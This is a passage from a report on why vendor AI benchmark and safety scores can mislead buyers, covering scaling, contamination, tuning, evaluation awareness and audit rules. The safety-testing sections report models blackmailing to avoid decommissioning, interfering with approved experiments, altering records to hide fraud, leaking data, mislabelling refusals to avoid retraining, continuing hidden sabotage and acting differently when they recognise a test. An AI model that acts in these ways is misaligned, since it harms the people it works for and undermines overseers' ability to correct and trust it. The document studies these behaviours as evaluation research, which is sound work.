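Under the new cap, a system can score 100% without matching the median human's efficiency on every level. In a five-level game, a system that earned 115% on the first four levels would need only 70% on the last and hardest to average 100%, so it could take about 20% more actions than the human on that level. This is a small flaw, and the new cap is probably fairer overall, but ARC Prize still says that a system scoring 100% has matched or beaten the median human's efficiency on every level, which fits the old rule better.

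A person wouldn't typically score 100% either, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes the median only among players who completed the level, leaving out those who got stuck. ARC Prize published a table of 342 attempts by people at the 25 public games, and its rows add up to 145 attempts that finished the whole game, or 42%. ARC Prize claims only that people *can* solve every game, meaning that at least two people solved each one, and the data support that.

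As the forum user momom2 pointed out, ARC-AGI-3's scale can't show how far a system exceeds human performance. A system gets the full 115% once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, so one that uses half as many gets no more. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. With one of the two harnesses ARC Prize tried, Astra scored 99.9%, which leaves almost no room for a better model to show an improvement. momom2 also argued that this choice of baseline, the squaring and the cap make ARC-AGI-3 close to a pass-or-fail test of whether a system matches the best humans. That claim is too strong, because a system that needs a few more actions than the baseline loses only part of the credit, and the baseline is no longer near the best human.

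### RE-Bench's starting and reference solutions

In METR's RE-Bench, the system starts with working code and tries to improve its result. The starting code scores 0 and a reference solution written by an expert scores 1. If the starting code reached 40% accuracy and the reference reached 80%, a system that reached 70% would score 0.75. Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which means the model got, on average, about a quarter of the way from the starting code to the reference.

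This scale gives no credit for the work already in the starting code. It also lets METR average scores from tasks measured in different units. The reference solution is a good answer but not the best possible one, so a system can score above 1.

METR later set a pass mark for the same tasks, using the average score of people who had worked on each task for seven to nine hours (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass mark, and a higher pass mark would make models look worse. Anyone who uses a label such as "human level" should therefore say who the humans were, how long they had and what help they got.

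### One model, two versions of an index

Revising an index can change a model's score by more than the gap between leading models' scores. Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026, and the scores of three models that stayed on it show the effect.

| Index version | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| 4.3 | 51 | 53 | 47 |

Astra's score fell by 8 points, but there is no sign in these figures that the model got worse. On version 4.1.1, Astra was 2 points behind Opus 5 and level with its predecessor, Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports the launch verdict that Astra performed about as well as Sol on the index. On version 4.3, Astra was 2 points ahead of Opus 5 and 6 ahead of Sol.

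Between those versions, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 on 4 September. It added AA-Briefcase and a test on long PDF documents, and dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models were already scoring near its maximum. It also raised the share of the index that comes from private test material from 20% to 40%. Astra led Sol by 4 points on this version. Version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA and a harder edition of the terminal test. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 points on the new terminal test, which has a weight of 10% and so accounts for about 2 of the 6 points between them.

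These are good reasons to revise an index, since a test that every leading model passes can't distinguish between them. Although the changes came within days of Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis had been planning them for months, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still led on version 4.2. Both facts count against the suspicion that the changes were meant to help OpenAI. Astra's improvement over Sol therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of work tested.

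Even a minor revision can noticeably change a model's score. In August, version 4.1.1 mainly changed the AI models that grade some of the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

The easiest mistake is to compare scores from different versions. The Decoder reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had that top score of 50 in January 2026. Astra scored 53 in September on a harder version of the test, so the 3-point difference doesn't measure how much models improved in those eight months.

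### Undoing the scaling

A normalised score is fair to use if the vendor publishes enough for a reader to get back to the raw result. That means the raw results themselves, the floor and ceiling, any weights and the version of the test. The reader can then reverse the formula:

raw result = floor + score × (ceiling − floor) / 100

For the invented vendor, this gives 60 + 97 × 29 / 100, or about 88%. The calculation is quick with the anchors, but the launch post doesn't give them.

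Averages and caps are harder to undo. Many different sets of results can have the same average, so the reader needs the score on each test. A capped score of 100 could stand for any result at or above the ceiling, so the reader needs the raw result to tell which.

Artificial Analysis nearly meets this standard, because it publishes its weights, its formula for Elo ratings and a record of changes between versions. ARC Prize publishes its formula and the human replays for the public games. It can't publish the hidden games behind its official scores without spoiling them, so readers have to trust its arithmetic for those scores. The invented vendor, by contrast, could have added "88% of trials passed, on a scale from 60% to 89%" to its launch post without revealing any scenarios.

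## Whether the test still measures what is claimed

The 88% could be a poor guide to how the product treats patients, even if the vendor publishes its scale and the hospital's own graders confirm the score. The scenarios are public, so the vendor could have prepared the product for them.

Publishing a test lets outsiders check its questions and rules, but it also changes what the test measures, much as announcing a fixed route would for a driving test. A learner could pass by memorising the route, by practising on similar streets, or by driving carefully only because an examiner was in the car, and still be a bad driver. In AI testing, the corresponding problems are contamination, tuning and evaluation awareness.

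| Problem | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contains test items or descriptions of them | A lower score on held-out or rewritten scenarios, or a search of the training data |
| Tuning | The vendor trains on similar material, or adjusts the system until it passes | Disclosure of the training material, scores from before and after, or a lower score on scenarios of a different kind |
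| Evaluation awareness | The system recognises the test and behaves differently | Remarks about being tested, or different behaviour when researchers make the test more realistic or suppress the recognition inside the model |

Tuning isn't always a fault. If the hospital mainly needs a product that answers medication questions, a vendor that trains its product on thousands of such questions has improved it in the way the hospital wants. Tuning is misleading when the test is a small sample of something much broader, such as whether a system behaves well in situations nobody anticipated.

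### Leaked questions and practised ones

Vendors try to keep test material out of their training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters. The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. The second drops any document that shares more than 40% of its 20-token runs with a test. The third searches for canary strings, distinctive character sequences that test authors include so developers can find and exclude the material.

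Some material from AIME 2025, a high school mathematics competition, still got into the training data as rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by models. On one problem, Opus 4.5 arrived at the fraction 27,903/32,768 and had to add the numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem, which it had probably memorised. Opus 4.5 scored 92.77% on the competition without tools, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated this score. A buyer could not have detected the contamination from the score alone.

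Tuning can raise a score even if no test questions leak. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave some models extra training on the kind of task a test uses. This reproduced the sort of score gap usually seen between newer and older models, and the gap closed when every model got the same training.

The researchers also looked at two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC (a question set unrelated to ARC-AGI). Newer models had no suspicious advantage on either when completing a text, but one appeared when the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple choice is the likelier explanation. A hospital can run a similar check by asking for the same medical judgement in two formats.

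The Opus 4.5 system card also contains a correction about ARC-AGI-1, an older ARC Prize test in which a model must find the rule behind a few pairs of grids. Anthropic first reported that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. In November 2025 it corrected this to a mixture of the public training and test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with ARC Prize's results from the semi-private set, on which the model had not trained.

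The 80.0% that ARC Prize measured for Opus 4.5 on the semi-private set can't come from memorising the public answers. But the model had been trained on more puzzles of this type than readers first thought, and ARC-AGI-1 is supposed to measure reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. On ARC-AGI-2, for which Anthropic did no specific training, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. Because ARC-AGI-2 is harder, the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much the training helped. Comparing ARC-AGI-1 scores from before and after the training on public puzzles would show that.

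### A perfect score on a blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic published a test in which a model works as an agent in a fictional organisation. The model learns from emails that an employee plans to decommission it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score, meaning they never blackmailed anyone.

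In a footnote, Anthropic lists scores of zero for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Sonnet 4.5 scored above zero but well under 1%. Anthropic adds that information about the test in the training data may have affected the more recent models' results. The test was famous, so the training data could easily have included text identifying blackmail as the wrong answer.

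The longer technical post *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Anthropic finished the main training of both models before it published the blackmail test, so the published test couldn't have been in that training data, and contamination can't explain the improvements in these experiments.

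The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of bad behaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Situations close to the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
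| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The material in the last row is quite different from the tests. In it, a user is tempted to break a rule, and the AI only gives advice. The AI has no tools, and nobody is threatening to shut it down. This material worked as well as a set of text about 28 times larger that was written to resemble the tests.

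Kutasov and colleagues then used a separate, broader assessment of the models' behaviour and found that training on material similar to the tests had not reduced bad behaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. A vendor could therefore cut its failure rate on a published safety test from 22% to about 1% and leave its product behaving about as badly in other situations. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that gives readers a reason to doubt some of its own scores.

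The reason applies most to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the only released models that Anthropic trained on situations resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In Haiku 4.5's system card, Anthropic declined to report full results on an expanded version of the suite because the model often remarked that it was being tested, and wrote that it didn't trust the suite to show how the model would behave in real extreme situations. Months later, Anthropic counted Haiku 4.5 as the first model with a perfect score.

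### How much of the improvement is real

The best argument that the improvement is real is that, starting with Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped training on situations resembling the test and used more general material. This included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. In one experiment, training on such documents and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, and scores on the broader assessment improved too. Those scores should not have improved if Anthropic had only taught its models to pass one test.

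Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a review of that model's safety testing, the blogger Zvi argues that awareness isn't the main reason for its better results. The model's behaviour also improved in test situations that could easily have come up in ordinary use, so it couldn't have known they were tests. This is a good argument about the overall trend, but it is weaker for the blackmail story, which is much more contrived than an ordinary request.

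*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct measurement of the effect on the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested. Suppressing these signals might also change other parts of the model's reasoning, so 7% isn't necessarily its true rate. Sonnet 4.5 was also trained close to the test, and later models might react differently. Still, part of its near-perfect score probably depended on recognising the test.

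Anthropic has also tuned to the test in a weaker sense. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their training data and compared the results on tests that included blackmail. Even when a model never trains on a test, repeatedly using the test to choose the training method makes the final score a little less independent.

The combined evidence makes it likely that Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards behave better than Opus 4 did, and not only in this story. It doesn't show that they won't act against the people they work for. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the 0% result comes from their current tests and can't rule out harmful actions in situations those tests miss.

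In one of their tests, about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the hospital plans to give its assistant another name, it should test the assistant under that name.

### New scenarios in summer 2026

In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published their follow-up, a search for harmful behaviour that the old test missed. They wrote simulated workplaces, used an AI auditor called Petri to play the people and run the tools, and then read the transcripts themselves. When they found a compelling failure, they ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models and used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the results.

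In the first scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its team has approved. The researchers counted how often the agent secretly interfered and how often it interfered but told the team. In the second, a founder who is closing his startup wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself, and the researchers counted the runs in which the agent altered company records. In the third, an agent believes its company has published a false safety claim, and the researchers counted the runs in which the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company. All figures in the table are out of 20.

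| Model | Secret interference | Disclosed interference | Altered records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not run | Not run | 13 | 1 |
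| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The first four models in the table had perfect scores on the blackmail test. In 80 runs of each new scenario, they never interfered secretly, which fits the view that Anthropic's training helped beyond blackmail. But they interfered openly without permission in 34 runs, altered records in 13 and leaked information in 5. A buyer would have been wrong to take the perfect score to mean that the agent wouldn't act against its users or help them hide fraud.

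The table doesn't rank companies fairly, because Lynch and colleagues developed each scenario by trying it on particular models, such as Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the experiment about interference. A model's high count may partly reflect a scenario that suited its weaknesses. A low count may mean that nobody looked for a version that would make the model fail. With only twenty runs, even a count of zero is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

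Opus 4.5's score of zero leaks also depends on what the researchers counted. In an earlier run, Opus 4.5 gave a frightened colleague evidence and helped her word a question to outside researchers so that she could raise the false claim without appearing to be a whistleblower. The researchers who ran the test left this kind of coaching out of the count because they had no reliable way to score it automatically.

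A model may not always behave better when it recognises a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that the interference scenario might be a test, more often than any other model did. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction, but they count against assuming that a model will behave well whenever it recognises a test.

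The researchers also asked models to grade 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the prompt said that developers would use this label to train future models out of such refusals. Claude models gave the wrong label between 62.2% (Opus 4.6) and 85.6% (Mythos Preview) of the time. The rates for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 ranged from 1.1% to 14.4%, though the transcripts concerned issues on which Claude models tend to have strong views.

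When the prompt attached the same consequence to the "compliant" label instead, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of compliance also reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. The invented vendor used its own model as the grader, so the hospital should check whether the grading prompt included any consequences for a product that failed.

### AISI's search for sabotage

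UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tests for a related danger, that an AI agent working inside an AI company might sabotage research meant to make future models safer. It covers pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model worked through research tasks without human help, in scenarios drawn from a set of 297. AI graders looked for sabotage, and people reviewed the cases the graders flagged.

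AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help with safety research, though earlier models often had. These results are stronger evidence than a perfect score on three stories that Anthropic wrote, because an outside body designed the scenarios and there were many more of them.

In a second test, UK AISI gave each model a work history in which sabotage was already under way, to see whether the model would continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In the cases where Mythos Preview continued and the history contained reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match what it told users 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model would rarely inherit such a history in real use, so AISI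 treats these results as less direct evidence. But they show that Mythos Preview could hide sabotage that another system had started.

AISI also warns that it tested a limited number of situations, and that all four models could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. That doesn't prove they were thinking about the difference during the test. In an earlier AISI report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance at recognising AISI's test software when it ran ordinary tasks, but Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 could pick out the sabotage scenarios. The content of the scenarios was therefore probably a stronger clue than the software. If so, using more ordinary scenarios might solve a problem that more realistic software wouldn't.

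The earlier tests found no sabotage either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that they could have missed a model that was willing to sabotage research but was waiting until it was very confident it wouldn't be caught, or for some other trigger. More runs of the same scenarios would not rule out such a model.

After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour in those incidents, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. If a later model passes these tests, that will be good evidence that Anthropic fixed this problem, but weaker evidence that its assessments would catch a different serious problem.

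Another response is to make tests harder to recognise. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that comments about being tested appeared more often in Opus 4.8's output than in that of its recent predecessors. Anthropic responded by piloting the model internally and using simulated environments that it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real ones, and the results looked good. A hospital can do the same during a pilot by mixing test messages with ordinary ones, as long as staff see every reply before a patient does.

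### When the test itself is wrong

A vendor that follows a published method exactly also repeats its mistakes. Anthropic's corrections to the airline section of τ²-bench, a simulated customer service test, show how much these mistakes can matter. Opus 4.5 lost marks in that section for using the airline loophole described earlier, and there were other errors in the tasks and grading. Anthropic corrected these problems and ran three models on the original and corrected versions.

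| Model | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

On the original version, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were tied, and Opus 4.1 was 7 points behind. On the corrected version, Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by about 10 points, and Opus 4.1 had caught up with Sonnet 4.5. A faithful run of the published test would have badly misled someone choosing between these models.

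Anthropic benefited from its own corrections, so a buyer should want someone else to confirm them. It did submit them to the test's authors, and it recommended against using the original section to compare models. (Elsewhere in the same system card, it gives Opus 4.5's score on the original version as 67.9%.)

Errors are common even in respected tests. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, and OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified partly because of errors in it. A reader should look for a list of known errors before treating 100% as the best possible score. If the answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions, a system that always gives the right answer will score about 90%. A score of 97% on that test would be reason to suspect that the system had learned the answer key.

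### Rewriting the hospital's scenarios

The hospital can check for contamination without seeing the vendor's training data. Its clinicians could rewrite each of the 40 scenarios to use a different drug and patient but require the same kind of judgement, and keep the new versions from the vendor until the test. At the earlier prices of $500 per scenario and $20 per graded run, 40 new scenarios with ten runs each would cost $28,000.

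Suppose the product passes 74% of the new trials, compared with 88% of the old ones. If the hospital pairs each new scenario with its original and the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, the 14-point drop has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 22 points. Luck is then an unlikely explanation, but the clinicians may have accidentally written harder scenarios. To find out, the hospital could run both sets on an older product whose training ended before the methodology came out. If that product does equally well on both, the new scenarios probably aren't harder, and the vendor's product has probably learned something specific to the published ones.

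If the product does just as well on the new scenarios, the vendor may still have tuned it for this type of question. The hospital should ask what the vendor trained on and what the product scored before that training. It should also add kinds of scenarios the methodology doesn't include, such as a patient who misunderstands discharge instructions. The vendor's description of its training data can't replace this testing, because similar training data can produce very different behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step that rewrote the AI's answers to fit the constitution, training on the same kind of ethical advice left the rate of bad behaviour at 19% instead of about 1%.

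## What a publishable claim should state and who should check it

The hospital has had to ask the vendor for nearly everything it needed, from the list of missing scenarios to the scale behind the 97. Better rules would have required the vendor to publish most of this with its score. Computer and database companies already work under such rules, because they also run public tests on their own products and advertise the results.

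### Labels for a score nobody has checked

MLPerf is a group of tests, owned by the association MLCommons, that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to publish a result that MLCommons hasn't reviewed. The company must put the word "unverified" next to every such score and add that MLCommons has not verified it. It must also name the test version and the system it tested. If it compares the score with a verified one, it must warn readers that the unverified score may come from a different method. MLCommons gives violators three business days to take the material down and can ban them from submitting results in future.

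A score labeled unverified may still be correct. Only members and test partners of MLCommons can submit results for review, so a small company that is neither could run the test correctly and still have to call its result unverified.

MLCommons is stricter about AILuminate, its safety test for chat systems, which has over 24,000 prompts per language. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let vendors run practice versions in private but prohibit anyone from publishing the results. Only grades from the official test, which MLCommons runs, may appear in public. One practice version uses the same private grader as the official test, so a vendor could keep adjusting its system until it scored well with that grader. The ban stops the vendor from advertising that practice score, but it has the drawback of also stopping critics from publishing bad results.

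The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes tests for computers, updated its fair-use rules in May 2026. If a run breaks even one mandatory rule, SPEC considers the result non-compliant. Researchers can still publish it if they disclose this, for example by writing "(nc)" after the name of the metric. Companies can publish estimates only for tests where SPEC allows them, and must label them as estimates. SPEC warns that its software may print an official-looking number even after a run that broke the rules, so the company has to check that the run followed the rules before publishing.

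SPEC also lets a company divide its result by a competitor's or combine several results into an index, but the company can't present the new number as a SPEC metric. Under a similar rule, the hypothetical vendor could still publish its 97, but not as "97/100 on the published methodology".

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) sets tests for database systems. TPC (2019) requires anyone who publishes results from an unaudited or modified run to put "Derived from" before the test's name, note every deviation and state that the results aren't comparable with official ones. Members who break the fair-use rules can be fined up to $10,000 per infraction and, at worst, expelled.

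At first TPC only recommended audits. Tech Monitor reports that TPC made them compulsory, at the supplier's expense, while tightening its rules against special settings that some manufacturers had used to improve their ratings. Today, TPC's *Submission Checklist* requires an independent auditor for five of its tests, while a board of TPC members can review the others. A company that uses an auditor has to contact one before the performance runs begin and can't discuss the result publicly until TPC has posted it.

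Other members, which may include the company's competitors, can then challenge the result. Under its *Policies v6.20*, TPC withdraws a result it finds non-compliant. If the deviation is insignificant, the company can keep the result but has 30 days to publish an explanation that estimates how much the deviation mattered. The invented vendor could not use this exception, because the scenarios it left out could put its pass rate anywhere between 59% and 92%.

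| If the methodology belonged to | What the invented vendor could publish |
|---|---|
| MLCommons, under its MLPerf rules | Probably nothing until it followed the method, then a score marked "unverified" |
| SPEC | An estimate, marked as one, if the test allows estimates |
| TPC | A result "derived from" the methodology, with every deviation listed and no comparison with official results |
| MLCommons, under its AILuminate rules | Nothing |
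| ARC Prize | An entry on its community leaderboard, with a warning that it can't verify self-reported scores |

These rules depend on an owner who can enforce them through trademarks, membership or control of the official results. An AI test that anyone can download may have no such owner, but its authors can still ask for a label like the "non-official" one on Unizen's score.

### What a report should contain

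A warning label doesn't show how the company ran the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting that information. The checklist covers tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though they think much of it applies to other subjects.

STREAM has 28 questions, but some are alternatives, such as separate sets for human graders and AI graders. A report should give the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the number of runs. If an AI model did the grading, the report should state whether anyone compared it with human graders or other AI graders. McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. STREAM covers only reporting quality, so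 a company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so low marks don't mean that anyone broke a promise. The reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025.

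Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. The documentation of any single test was much less complete. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the model's capabilities were elicited, or specific conditions under which the company would change its conclusion.

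An omission in OpenAI's report hid a difference between two models. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on virology questions that each asked for a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later published and recommended a harder format in which the model must find all the correct answers. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report mentioned the single-answer format, but readers could not tell that it might be too easy to separate the models. Because the test measured dangerous knowledge, the tie made o3 look safer than it was.

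Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts took a harder format than Gemini did, so that comparison favors Gemini.

### How little developers disclose

*Evaluation Cards* proposes a standard record that joins a score to the details of the test, the run and the model. The record would replace a loose test name with a full path. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on MATH-500, a particular set of problems, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

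The researchers also applied their proposal to about 100,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so a buyer looking for a score from a second party usually won't find one. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or maximum answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the results.

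Developers did worst at reporting these settings. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and developers filled in 0.0%. That may overstate the difference, because the database can import settings automatically from several common testing tools, while a developer may have described its settings in a PDF that nobody entered. But a buyer would have to search the same PDFs, and 16.6% is still a poor rate for outsiders.

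When more than one organisation reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. This is compatible with the small average gap between developers' and outsiders' scores, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Without the settings, nobody can tell which differences come from the method and which from exaggeration.

Anthropic recommended several of the same disclosures in a paper that Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates to 13 November 2026. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wants developers to check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results.

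Anthropic also warns against relying on refusal rates, since refusing to help someone in crisis is a failure. It recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. It also recommends testing longer conversations, because a model that answers the first message well may answer the fifth badly. The invented vendor should say whether its 400 trials were single messages or conversations, since a worried patient will rarely stop after one question.

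### Five ways to check a claim

A vendor's disclosure is its own account of what it did. Verifying that account takes more work, and different checks catch different problems.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the disclosure with the published method | Missing scenarios, a different scale, arithmetic that doesn't add up | Anything the vendor misreports |
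| Re-grading the transcripts | Grading errors and overlooked critical failures | Deleted trials and edited transcripts |
| Watching the vendor run the test | Wrong settings and discarded trials | Practice before the observer arrived |
| Re-running the test without the vendor | Results that nobody else can reproduce | Training on the public scenarios |
| Running a fresh held-out test | Contamination and narrow tuning | Different behaviour when the system recognises a test |

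The number of transcripts to re-grade depends on the claim. If the vendor's grader overlooked ten critical failures among the 400 trials, a clinician who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the grader overlooked only one, the chance would be 25%. A random sample is therefore a good way to check the 88%, but somebody should read all 400 transcripts to check a claim of zero critical failures.

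An observer at a witnessed run needs to know that the vendor is testing the product it sells. The observer should record the version and settings, keep a copy of every output and count the trials as they start, including any that crash. Even with these checks, the vendor could have rehearsed on the same scenarios for months before the run.

An outsider who re-runs the test will normally get a somewhat different result from the vendor's. In the vendor's records, the variance between runs of the same scenario was 0.053. If an outsider ran the same 40 scenarios five times each, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates would be √(0.053/400 + 0.053/200), or about 2 points. An outside result of 86% would be unremarkable. A result of 80% would be four standard errors below the vendor's, so the difference probably wouldn't be due to chance. The cause might be an innocent difference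 in settings, which is another reason to publish them.

A fresh test is the most informative check for the hospital, but it still covers only some of the situations patients will bring. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside a test's specific settings.

At the earlier figure of $20 per graded run, re-running the 40 scenarios five times each would cost $4,000, compared with $28,000 for the fresh test. The hospital could start by having the clinicians review the transcripts, and stop there if they found a critical failure.

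### What "audited" can mean

An audit can combine several of these checks and add interviews and internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels were designed for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and they apply to whole organisations as well as single products.

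| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditors didn't sample |
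| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and serious misrepresentation | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

For a vendor's own score, the big difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. An AAL-1 auditor could therefore spend weeks with the invented vendor without learning that it had discarded four bad campaigns.

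In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, but judged the two highest levels not yet feasible. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of how hard auditing is and also stand to benefit from more of it.

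An audit also goes out of date. A company may change its model or the software around it within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. For the hospital, a certificate for last year's version would be weak evidence about the version on sale now.

### Objections to outside checking

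A small medical software company can't pay $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, but it doesn't need one to support a single score. Clinicians could read all 400 transcripts in about 33 hours. Rules can also reduce the number of results that need review before publication. For some of its tests, SPEC reviews one result from each of a company's test locations. Once SPEC accepts that result, the location can publish later ones without prior approval. An AI test's owner could do the same for vendors that have shown they can run the test properly.

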